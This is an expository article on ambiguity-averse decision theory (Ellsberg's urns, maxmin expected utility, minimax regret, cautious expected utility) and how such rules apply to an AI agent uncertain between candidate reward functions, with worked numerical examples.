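# Ambiguity-averse decision rules for agents uncertain about their reward

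## Several candidate rewards and two kinds of uncertainty

Ambiguity-averse decision rules are for agents who have no single set of probabilities they can trust. The rules value an option less because its odds are unknown. Economists began to develop them in earnest in the 1980s, two decades after Daniel Ellsberg published a pair of thought experiments in which many sensible people make choices that no set of probabilities can explain.

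Artificial agents can face the same problem with their own goals. A designer commonly gives an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to outcomes or behaviour, and the agent tries to make that number high. If the agent has to learn the function from examples, more than one function may fit them all, and these functions are its candidate rewards. They may assign very different numbers in a new case, and the agent must then act without knowing which function its designers meant.

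### How one lesson yields several rewards

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the term model splintering for when conditions change so much that once-valid definitions and concepts stop being valid. The definition of death is an example. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. With modern medicine, a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. The paper imagines a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to carry the concept over to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In their view, every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features that can stop occurring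 together.

Sometimes a concept has only one plausible extension to new cases. A car in a new colour, for example, is still a car. Other concepts have more than one legitimate extension. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which can be extended to either the physicist's quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, or the sensation of a hot or cold day. A reward based on the old, undivided notion of temperature would now be two different rewards.

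CoinRun, a simple platform game, is a standard small example in machine learning. The player earns reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the right in the training levels. Franklin and colleagues recount that when agents trained on these levels were given levels with the coin somewhere else, they tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand side. "Get the coin" and "get to the right" earn identical scores on every training level, so more training on those levels could not have distinguished them. One response, which *CoinRun* (2023) calls diversification, is to train a collection of models and pick among them afterwards. DivDis, a method of this kind, gives one network several output heads and penalizes them when their predictions on new, unlabelled data carry information about one another.

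Learning a reward function, rather than just a behaviour, does not remove the problem. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses small gridworlds to show that many different reward functions may favour the same behaviour in a given environment. A learned reward function that relies on an accidental correlation can seem correct in that environment, but an agent trained on it can earn none of the true reward in a new one.

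The clearest formal account comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target, prefer dirt paths and stay off the grass. Her training world has no lava in it, so she never thinks to mention lava. They propose that the robot treat her written reward as evidence of what she wants, and not as the definition of it. A written reward w̃ is likely, given a true reward w\*, to the extent that the behaviour it produces in training is good by the standard of w\*:

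P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here w\* lists how much each type of terrain truly matters, φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot covers in training when it follows w̃, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Training contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero. The weight w\* gives to lava is therefore multiplied by zero, and a reward that heavily penalizes lava explains Alice's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. Unless the robot's starting beliefs tie lava to some other terrain, the probability it assigns to the lava-penalizing reward stays at its starting value. Whoever programmed the robot set that value, and it is hard to say what would make it right.

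### Two rewards and three options

Suppose an agent learned from videos of people in which happy people got high scores and always looked happy. Two candidate rewards fit these videos. R1 rewards visible signs of happiness, and R2 rewards people being happy. Armstrong discusses a similar case in the AXRP interview. R1 fits the videos perfectly. R2 fits less well, but still far better than a reward for stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

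The agent now has three options. Option A covers the town in pictures of smiling faces. Option B puts on street festivals, which do people a moderate amount of good and have a moderate visible effect. Option C relieves a common but hidden illness, which does people a lot of good but has little visible effect.

| Option | Value if R1 is true | Value if R2 is true | Expected utility at equal weights |
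|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 50 |

An option, which economists call an act, is something the agent could do, together with what comes of it in each state. A state is one way in which the unknown matter might stand; here the states are the two candidate rewards. Utility is the number that measures how good a result is. (The table takes for granted that a point under R1 counts for as much as a point under R2, which is no small assumption.) A weighting is a probability distribution over the candidate rewards. The expected utility of an option f is the average of its utilities, with each state s counting in proportion to its probability p(s):

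EU(f) = Σ p(s) u(f(s))

Let p be the weight on R1. Then A is worth 100p, C is worth 20p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 60p, and B is a constant option, worth 40 for every p. A beats C when p is above one half, and C beats A when p is below it. At exactly one half both are worth 50, and at every other p the better of the two is worth more than 50, so no weighting makes B the best choice. B can still appeal to an agent that does not trust any particular p, because A might turn out to be worth 0 and C only 20. The maxmin rule picks B because it chooses the option with the best worst case.

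### Risk and ambiguity

Whether the agent should trust a single p depends on where p came from. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a roulette wheel. Ambiguity is uncertainty for which the agent has no single probability distribution it trusts. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of John and Lisa, a couple of seventy-year-old smokers who enter their medical details into five online calculators to find their chance of developing heart disease within ten years. John's results range from 25% to 53% and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. Probabilities are even harder to estimate for wars and financial crises, which lack the many separate past cases available for heart disease.

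In 1961 Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, traced ambiguity to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information about how likely things are. Confidence in an estimate depends on these qualities, but the estimate itself doesn't show how confident the person is. David Schmeidler, who later produced the first general axiomatic theory of choice under ambiguity, illustrated this with two coins, one shown to be fair by extensive testing and the other completely unknown. A Bayesian, who puts a probability on every unknown, would probably answer fifty-fifty for both, but would give the second answer "with a shrug", as Gilboa and Marinacci put it.

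Equal weights on R1 and R2 reflect a lack of evidence about which is correct. The principle of insufficient reason recommends them because nothing favours either candidate, but the weights it recommends depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, recall an objection from John Maynard Keynes. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book would have to give probability one half to "red", and by the same reasoning one half to "black" and one half to "blue", which is impossible because the probabilities add up to more than one.

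Candidate rewards have the same problem. If R1 is split into a reward for smiles and a reward for laughter, and both score the three options exactly as R1 did, equal weights now give a third to each of three candidates. A rises from 50 to about 67 and C drops from 50 to 40, level with B, even though only the way the candidates are listed has changed. Such splits are easy to find. Armstrong describes a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above an identical one. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower, but hundreds of fragments of the digits would distinguish the images just as well. Which of these features matter depends on which ones vary separately in later data.

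### The sure-thing principle and independence

The main reason to insist on a single weighting is a theorem the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. It shows that anyone whose preferences obey a handful of axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. An important one of these axioms is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result in some event, that shared result should not affect which option a person prefers. Ellsberg's rationale is that someone who would not prefer the second option if they knew the event would happen, and would not prefer it if they knew it wouldn't, should not prefer it when they don't know.

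Applied to rewards, the principle means that if A and C both score 10 under a third candidate reward, R3, the agent should make the same choice between them as it would if both scored 90 under R3.

To put it in symbols, write fEh for the option that gives what f gives if event E happens and what h gives if it does not, and read ≽ as "is at least as good as". For all options f, g, h and k and every event E,

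fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk.

The independence axiom makes the same demand where the chances are known. Suppose a coin of known bias decides what happens next. On tails the chooser gets lottery R in any case, and on heads gets either P or Q, according to a choice made beforehand. That choice should simply follow the preference between P and Q. For all lotteries P, Q and R and every α greater than 0 and at most 1,

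P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R.

Expected utility satisfies both conditions because it is a sum. Whatever two options share adds the same amount to each and cancels:

EU(fEh) − EU(gEh) = Σ p(s) [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))], summing over the states s in E.

The shared part h has dropped out.

### Ellsberg's two problems

Two urns hold 100 balls each, and each ball is either red or black. The known urn has exactly 50 of each colour. The chooser has no information about the mixture in the unknown urn. The chooser picks an urn and a colour to bet on, and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within an urn, but they preferred the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

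If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of a bet is the probability of winning it. If r is the chooser's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, the preference about red requires r < ½, and the preference about black requires 1 − r < ½, which means r > ½. No value of r satisfies both conditions. A different attitude to money would not remove the contradiction, since every bet has the same two possible payments. When people could suppose that a sample from the unknown urn had come up one red and one black, they were slightly less reluctant to draw from it, but the pattern of preferences remained.

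The three-colour problem uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r, so again no probabilities fit both preferences. Here the violation of the sure-thing principle is easy to see. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV are the same two bets except that both pay $100 on yellow. Under the principle, this change should not affect which bet people prefer. The last column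 of the table shows why it does. Adding a win on yellow turns the unknown chance of winning with black into a definite two thirds, and the definite one third with red into an unknown chance.

Ellsberg collected these answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experiments have confirmed the typical choices. Some of his respondents, including Savage, kept their answers even after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. Whether they were right to do so is still disputed.

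Fear of the worst outcome cannot explain these choices, because all four bets have the same worst outcome, $0, and the same best one. The bets differ in how widely the probability of winning could range. In the three-colour problem, the chooser knows that a third of the balls are red, so the possible distributions over red, black and yellow are (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Economists call this a set of priors. When the unknown is a reward, the counterpart is the set of plausible weightings, which are the weightings over candidate rewards that the agent does not rule out.

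### Options that give a lottery in each state

Theorists state most axioms about ambiguity in a setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, usually in Peter Fishburn's 1970 version. It separates the two kinds of uncertainty into a horse race with no given probabilities, followed by a spin of a roulette wheel with known odds. An option f assigns a wheel f(s) to each horse s. If horse s wins, the chooser spins f(s) and collects a prize. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe the wheel as a yardstick for measuring probabilities in the race. A person's probability that a horse will win is the chance of the best prize on a wheel that the person finds exactly as attractive as a bet that yields the same prize if the horse wins.

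Because wheels have numerical odds, options can mix. The mixture of f and g in proportions α and 1 − α is the option that gives, in each state, the corresponding mixture of their two lotteries:

(αf + (1 − α)g)(s) = αf(s) + (1 − α)g(s)

Here the horses are R1 and R2. An even mixture of A and B is worth 70 under R1 and 20 under R2, and an even mixture of C and B is worth 30 and 60. Independence now applies to whole options as well as to lotteries, so an agent that is indifferent between A and C must also be indifferent between these two mixtures. An agent that gives R1 and R2 equal weight is indifferent between them, because it values each mixture at 45.

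Gilboa and Marinacci list five axioms for this setting. Preferences rank all options, and do so transitively. An option whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall (monotonicity). Independence holds. If f is better than g and g better than h, then some mixture of f and h beats g and another falls short of it, so no option is infinitely good or bad. Lastly, the chooser is not indifferent among everything. Preferences satisfy all five exactly when there are a utility function u and a single probability distribution P such that the chooser ranks options by

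V(f) = Σₛ P(s) Σₓ f(s)(x) u(x),

where f(s)(x) is the chance of prize x on the wheel that f assigns to state s. The inner sum is the expected utility of that wheel, and the outer sum averages over the race. The preferences leave no freedom in P.

In this setting the two-urn choices violate independence. Let f be the bet on red from the unknown urn and g the bet on black from the same urn, with the chooser indifferent between them. If each is mixed in equal parts with g, independence requires ½f + ½g to be exactly as good as ½g + ½g, which is g. But ½f + ½g pays out with probability one half whether the ball is red or black, so the urn's unknown mixture no longer matters. The mixed bet is therefore as good as a bet on the known urn, which the usual chooser prefers to g.

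Schmeidler's theory, published in 1989, therefore keeps independence only among options whose values never move in opposite directions between states, because such options cannot offset each other's uncertainty. The values of A and C move in opposite directions, because A is at its best under R1, where C is at its worst.

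## What changes when the unknown is the reward and not the world

To apply this theory to rewards instead of urns, we only have to change the states from red and black to the candidate rewards R1 and R2. The decision rules then apply to the candidates' scores in the same way they applied to dollars.

Some engineers already plan this way. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, consider a planner with only a small sample of the rewards that each action brings. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment ruled partly by chance.) The sample suggests a distribution of rewards, and the true distribution may lie anywhere within a distance θ of it. The planner wants the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution within that distance. They prove that this amounts to maximizing

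E[r · x] − θ‖x‖∗

where r lists the rewards, x lists how often the plan takes each action in each situation, and the expectation uses the distribution that the sample suggests. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the second term penalizes plans that rely heavily on a few actions.

The distance θ is measured in points of reward. That makes sense if the points are dollars of profit and we are only unsure how many dollars an action will bring. It makes less sense for R1 and R2, which are two different accounts of what is good.

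### One result, two values

In Ellsberg's problems, $100 is worth the same whether the ball is red or black. The economists' theories assume this by using one utility function for all states, and the axioms for the maxmin rule depend on it. When the states are candidate rewards, the utility function varies from state to state. Option A leaves a town covered in pictures of smiling faces whichever reward is true. The economists define a constant option as one that gives the same prize in every state, so A is constant even though it is worth 100 under R1 and 0 under R2.

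The theory applies again if the scores themselves are the prizes. A then yields 100 points in one state and none in the other, while B gives 40 points in both, so B is constant in this sense. But this requires a point under R1 to be worth as much as a point under R2, and an agent may have no evidence that it is. Multiplying every R2 score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how R2 ranks the options or gambles over them, so someone who knew that R2 was true would act the same way with either version.

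An agent that does not know whether R2 is the true reward may act differently. The table shows what the agent chooses under three rules with R2's original scores, with those scores divided by four, and with 50 points added to each original score.

| Rule | Original scores | R2 divided by four | 50 added to R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | B | C | A |
| Highest average at equal weights | A and C tie | A | A and C tie |
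| Smallest maximum regret | B | A | B |

The minimum is the most sensitive to how the rewards are scaled and shifted. The minimums of A, B and C are originally 0, 40 and 20, so B is chosen. Dividing R2 by four makes them 0, 10 and 20, so C is chosen, and adding 50 to the original R2 makes them 50, 40 and 20, so A is chosen. The two candidate rewards represent the same preferences in all three cases.

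The third rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available. The regret of an option under a candidate reward is the difference between the best available score under that reward and the option's own score. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minimize over f: maxₛ [max_g uₛ(g) − uₛ(f)]

Under R1 the best option is A, with 100, so the regrets of A, B and C are 0, 60 and 80. Under R2 the best is C, with 80, and the regrets are 80, 40 and 0. The largest regrets are 80, 60 and 80, so B wins. Adding a constant to either reward raises the best score and each option's own score equally, so the regrets stay the same. Dividing R2 by four shrinks its regrets to 20, 10 and 0, and A then wins with a largest regret of 20.

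Minimax regret also has a drawback: adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change which option it does choose. Suppose the agent could also take option D, worth 0 under R1 and 160 under R2. The largest regrets of A, B, C and D are now 160, 120, 80 and 100, so the agent switches from B to C. Under the maxmin rule, it would still choose B.

### Scale and weight

For an agent that averages, a mistake about scale is the same as a mistake about probability. Equal weights on R1 and a quarter of R2 rank the options exactly as weights of 4/5 and 1/5 do with the original scores. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, discusses this as an obstacle to reading people's beliefs from their choices. For any two weightings p and q that give every state some probability,

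p(s) u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] u(x),

so an observer can always swap one set of probabilities for another by adjusting the utilities. Someone whose choices suggest that an event has probability one half might instead give it one third, and care half as much about prizes if it does not happen.

The maxmin rule is different because the weighting that gives the minimum changes from option to option, so an adjustment of the utilities that compensates for a new weighting in one case will usually fail in another. Baccelli proves that no alternative adjustment exists if the set of weightings contains as many linearly independent members as there are states, provided that the way utility depends on the state does not vary between options. With two candidate rewards, two different plausible weightings are enough. Choices therefore reveal more to an observer, but an agent's designer can no longer make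 up for a wrong scale by choosing different weightings, and has to get both the scale and the set of weightings right.

### The same problem between people

Welfare economists met this difficulty when they tried to combine different people's utilities. In 1970, Amartya Sen classified social choice rules by the comparisons between people that they require, and in 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers turned the classification into a set of theorems. Maximin, which favours the policy that is best for whoever is worst off, needs comparable utility levels, because one has to know whether Ann is worse off than Bob, but not by how much. Summing utilities needs comparable units, so that Ann's gain can be compared with Bob's loss regardless of who started out higher.

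The two requirements correspond to different changes in utility that preserve a rule's ranking. If uᵢ is person i's utility, maximin gives the same ranking when every uᵢ becomes φ(uᵢ), where φ is the same increasing function for everyone. (If the policies are lotteries and the uᵢ are expected utilities, φ must also be linear.) The sum gives the same ranking when every uᵢ becomes aᵢ + b uᵢ, where aᵢ can differ from person to person and b is positive and the same for everyone. Adding 50 to R2 alone is a change of the second kind but not the first, which is why it changes the ranking by minimum but not the ranking by average.

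Adding a separate constant to each candidate reward also leaves minimax regret's choice unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed, however, that when only units are comparable, the sum is the only rule that respects unanimous preferences, treats everyone alike and ranks any two policies without regard to what else is available. Their theorem doesn't rule out minimax regret because minimax regret violates the last condition, as option D showed. Sen proved that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when neither levels nor units are comparable, however precise each person's utilities are. With three or more policies, a rule that respects unanimity and ignores unavailable policies must then always follow one particular person's preferences. For an agent, this would mean following one candidate reward and disregarding the rest.

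The analogy between candidate rewards and people is limited because people have equal claims, whereas only one candidate reward is true and some are likelier than others. An agent therefore has no general reason to treat all the candidates alike, and it may use a weighted sum. But it still needs to put the rewards in a common unit for the weights to be meaningful.

### Ways to set a common scale

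A reward's scale has two free parts, its zero point and its unit, so two reference outcomes are enough to fix it. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, do this in a theory where the unknown state is a person's own future utility function. The person chooses a menu of options today and picks one of them later. In their first model the person will know the true utility function by then, and values a menu x at

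min over π in Π of ∫ max over β in x of u(β) dπ(u),

where Π is a set of distributions over utility functions. In the second model the person may have narrowed the functions down only to some set U, and then picks the option with the best minimum over U.

The first model gives the menu of A, B and C a value of 80 when every weighting is plausible, because the agent will take A for 100 points if R1 turns out to be true and C for 80 if R2 does. The second model gives the menu a value of 40, the value of B, if the agent will learn nothing before it acts.

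Epstein and colleagues need two assumptions for their first theorem: one specific option is certain to be the worst, and the best option's payoff is certain, whichever option that turns out to be. They call these axioms "excess baggage". The worst option then gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. None of A, B and C is worst under both rewards, so the agent would have to add an option that is, such as demolishing the town. It would also have to believe that the gap between the worst and best results matters equally under R1 and R2.

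A simpler version rescales each reward so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. B then scores 0.25 under R1 and 0.5 under R2, while A and C each score 1 under one reward and 0 under the other, so B has the best minimum. But this scale depends on which options are available. If the agent could also cause a disaster worth −900 under R1 and 0 under R2, B would score 0.94 under R1 and 0.5 under R2, and C would score 0.92 and 1. C would then have the best minimum, even though the agent was not going to choose the disaster.

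Another method rescales the candidate rewards so that they all have the same mean and variance over the options. In the example, the maxmin rule still picks B, but the equal-weight average now slightly favours C over A. This method gives the candidates equal influence in the sense that their scores are equally spread out. Like the 0-to-1 scale, it also inflates small differences. A reward under which the three options are worth 50, 50.1 and 49.9 would count as much as one under which lives depend on the choice.

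Sometimes the agent's training data supplies the reference outcomes. If the designers gave each training video a numerical score, any candidate that fits well has to give the videos roughly those scores, so R2 multiplied by a quarter would not fit. A happy scene and an unhappy one can then serve as the two reference points, and repeating something from the videos is close to a constant option, because the candidates roughly agree on its value. This seems the most principled of these methods where it is available, because the scale comes from what the designers taught and not from the menu of options. It does assume that a point is worth the same in a town covered with pictures, which is very unlike anything in the videos.

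If the designers only demonstrated good behaviour, or said which of two videos was better, R2 and a quarter of R2 may fit the data equally well. A learner can still infer a unit for the reward from the designers' mistakes if it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In inverse reward design, the number β sets how strongly mistakes depend on the stakes. The inferred unit is reliable only if the designers would be equally careful whichever reward was true.

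### Theories with several utility functions

It is also possible to do without a common scale. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, study preferences that leave some pairs of lotteries unranked but otherwise satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. They show that such preferences have a multi-utility representation, which is a set W of utility functions such that

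p ≽ q if and only if E_p(v) ≥ E_q(v) for every v in W.

Here E_p(v) is the expected utility of lottery p under v. Each comparison uses only one function, so the functions can be rescaled and shifted separately without affecting the ranking. But many options go unranked. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C under R1, and all three results reverse under R2, so the agent has no preference between any two of them. It can only rule out an option such as a poor festival worth 30 under both rewards, because B is better under each. To choose among A, B and C, it needs a further rule, such as keeping to a default.

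Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives conditions under which someone ranks lotteries by their minimum expected utility over a set of utility functions. This is the maxmin rule applied directly to candidate rewards, but the theorem starts from the person's choices, and the functions have whatever scales reproduce those choices. An agent that starts with R1 and R2 and has to work out what to choose has no such choices to fit the scales to.

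Cautious expected utility replaces points with money. In this model, from Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, a person has a set W of utility functions for money, finds the certainty equivalent of a lottery under each, and goes by the lowest:

V(p) = inf over v in W of c(p, v), where c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p(v)).

Someone offered an even chance of $0 or $10,000 might think it is worth between $3,500 and $4,500. A cautious person would pay at most $3,500. Rescaling v makes no difference, because the certainty equivalent is measured in money, not points. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every v, so every sure sum is a constant option.

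The model accounts for the well-known tendency to give extra value to certainty. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is inconsistent with expected utility, because the second pair offers a one-quarter chance of each option in the first. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with only two utility functions, valuing each gamble by whichever function gives the lower amount. The 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth about $2,904, less than the sure $3,000, while the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth about $535 and the 25% chance of $3,000 about $530.

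Cautious expected utility is also connected to multi-utility preferences. Suppose someone starts with an incomplete ranking and chooses a sure sum over a lottery unless the ranking places the lottery at least as high. Only one completion of the ranking follows this rule, and it is cautious expected utility with the same set W.

These utility functions differ only in their attitudes to risk, and more money is better under all of them, whereas candidate rewards differ about what is worth having. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) comes closer to that case by adding other goods and converting their value into money. In its example, a mug may be worth $1 or $2. A cautious person would pay only $1 for the mug but would want $2 to sell it, because the worst case for a buyer is that it is worth $1 and the worst case for a seller is that it is worth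 $2.

An agent could do the same with R1 and R2. Suppose that handing out cash is worth 2 points per $1,000 under both. C is then worth $10,000 under R1 and $40,000 under R2, so the agent would pay at most $10,000 to be able to carry it out and would want at least $40,000 to give it up. B is worth $20,000 under both rewards, and A is worth either $50,000 or nothing, so the cautious choice is B. Multiplying R2 by any number doesn't change these amounts, because the score for cash changes by the same factor.

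The agent's choice still depends on the good it uses as a unit. Suppose an hour's company for someone who lives alone is worth 1 point under R1 and 4 under R2. Measuring in hours of company in effect divides R2 by four. A is then worth 100 or 0, B is worth 40 or 10, and C is worth 20 under both rewards, so the cautious choice is C. Certainty equivalents determine how to scale the rewards against each other only if some good should count as equally valuable whichever reward is true. Money is a natural choice for a shopper, but an agent unsure of what its designers value may have no such good.

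### Combining rewards that conflict

R1 and R2 came from the same lesson, but candidate rewards can also come from lessons that contradict each other. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who asks for avocado toast but has almost always chosen cake in the past. A method that learns from her request infers that she wants toast, while one that learns from her past choices infers that she wants cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the likelihoods from the two sources. If one method rests on a false assumption, every possible reward is very unlikely according to at least one source, and the result can be useless. The paper proposes that the agent retreat to a wider distribution over rewards and maximize expected reward under it.

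A common shortcut is to add the two inferred rewards, θ₁ + αθ₂, where α sets their relative importance. The scale problem then becomes one of choosing α. In the paper's second example, an assistant books one of four flights for Alice: ($1, 9 hours), ($2, 5 hours), ($6, 2 hours) or ($9, 1 hour). One inferred reward subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The five-hour flight has the highest sum when α = 1, but the two-hour flight does when α = ¼. In either case the assistant acts as if it knew how Alice trades time for money, when it would do better to ask her.

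The paper's own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour rather than scores. It simulates one agent pursuing the first reward and another pursuing the second, and pools their behaviour in a random proportion. It then infers a reward that would explain the pooled behaviour, and repeats the process to build a distribution over rewards. The mixing step largely avoids the problem of scale, because a plan that is best for one reward is also best for any positive multiple of it. Scale matters again when the agent averages over the inferred rewards. An assumption about how noisily the simulated agents act fixes the size of each one.

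Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward in the MIRD distribution earns at least as much true reward as one following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest. With R1 and R2 as inputs, it would ensure 20 points if R1 is true and nothing if R2 is, whereas B gives 40 in both cases.

They tested several methods in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into either cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible. One reward gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other does the reverse, and both give 1 for pasta. Pasta thus corresponds to option B, and an agent using the maxmin rule on the two rewards would cook it. The agent in the experiment was instead penalized for actions that would reduce what it could later achieve under the rewards in its distribution.

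What this agent should do depends on how the inferred rewards went wrong. If any single number in them may be mistaken, Alice might want pasta rather than cake or toast, so the agent should leave the flour unused until it knows more. It did so under the methods that allowed for such a reward. If instead the two rewards are right wherever they lead to the same behaviour, pasta is ruled out, because neither reward would lead an agent to make it. The agent should then make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast, and it did so under MIRD.

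## Maxmin expected utility

So far the maxmin rule has meant choosing the option with the best score under its worst candidate reward. This is the extreme case of a more general rule, maxmin expected utility, which also lets the agent use what it knows about how likely the candidates are. The agent has a set C of plausible weightings, works out an option's expected utility under each of them, and goes by the lowest:

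V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s))

Suppose the agent is confident only that the weight p on R1 is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Option A is worth 100p, which is lowest at p = 0.2, where it is 20. Option C is worth 80 − 60p, which is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 32. B is worth 40 throughout, so the agent chooses B. Other sets give other choices:

| Plausible weights on R1 | A | B | C | Choice |
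|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 50 | 40 | 50 | A and C tie |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 44 | C |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 32 | B |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 40 | 20 | B |

The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single weighting. When the set contains every weighting, the rule scores each option by its minimum over the candidates, because one of the weightings puts all the weight on the candidate under which the option scores lowest. The rule chooses B only if the set includes some values of p below 0.4, where A is worth less than 40, and some above two thirds, where C is worth less than 40. An agent that is sure only that p is close to one half will therefore not choose B.

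The theory assumes that C is closed and convex. A closed set includes its endpoints, so there is always a lowest value. A convex set includes every average of its members. Requiring convexity changes no choices, because an option's expected utility is a straight-line function of p and is therefore lowest at one end of the interval. An agent that considered only the weights 0.2 and 0.8 would value every option the same as one that also considered every weight in between.

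The rule accounts for the typical choices in both of Ellsberg's problems. If the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth 0.4, while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5. In the three-colour problem, if the chance of black is between 1/6 and 1/2, bet I is worth 1/3, bet II 1/6, bet III 1/2 and bet IV 2/3.

### The six axioms

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) showed that the rule represents exactly the preferences that satisfy six axioms, which they stated in the setting of horse races and roulette wheels. The idea of using a range of probabilities was older, and they credit Cedric Smith with suggesting it in 1961.

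Four of the axioms are the ones that expected utility theory uses alongside independence: weak order (a complete and transitive ranking), continuity, non-degeneracy and monotonicity.

Monotonicity requires that an option at least as good as another in every state also be at least as good overall, which relies on judging a prize the same way in every state. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) point out in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* that the axiom implicitly rules out state-dependent preferences. Candidate rewards therefore need a common scale before the axiom is applied.

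In place of independence, which covers mixtures with any third option, Gilboa and Schmeidler put two weaker conditions. The first is certainty independence, which applies only when the third option is constant. For all options f and g, every constant option h and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h exactly when f ≻ g,

where ≻ means "is better than".

The example shows why the third option has to be constant. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, B is worth 40 and C is worth 32. Mixing each evenly with a constant 10 gives 25 and 21, so B stays ahead. But mixing B evenly with A gives 70 under R1 and 20 under R2, which is worth 30, while mixing C evenly with A gives 60 and 40, which is worth 44. The ranking reverses because A does well where C does badly, so it offsets C's uncertainty but adds uncertainty to B. (Whether an agent can get the 44 by tossing a coin between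 A and C is a separate question.) A constant option cannot offset uncertainty, because mixing with a constant only changes the scale and location of the results, equally in every state and for both options (Siniscalchi 2005, *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*).

Certainty independence still implies that the agent's caution cannot depend on how well off it is. Adding 1,000 points to every option under every candidate must leave the ranking unchanged. People do not seem to behave this way. In *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido in which people tended to become less ambiguity-averse as they became better off. In *A test of (weak) certainty independence*, König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023) also found behaviour that conflicts with the axiom, and they call for models in which a person's attitude to ambiguity can depend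 on the chances of winning.

These results concern people, and an agent's designer might want constant caution anyway. A designer who doesn't want it could use a version of the rule that Ozbek describes, in which the set of weightings depends on the option's value. If the set ran from 0.2 to 0.8 at low values but only from 0.4 to 0.6 at high ones, adding 1,000 points to everything would make the agent switch from B to C.

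The second new condition is uncertainty aversion. For all options f and g and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

if f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f,

where ∼ means "is exactly as good as". A mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either of them. If the weight on R1 were between 0.32 and 0.8, for instance, A and C would both be worth 32, and an even mixture of them would be worth 46.4. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues describe the axiom as a liking for smoothing utility across states, which leaves the agent less exposed to not knowing their probabilities. An agent that judged options by their highest expected utility would violate it, because mixing would dilute the very extremes that it values.

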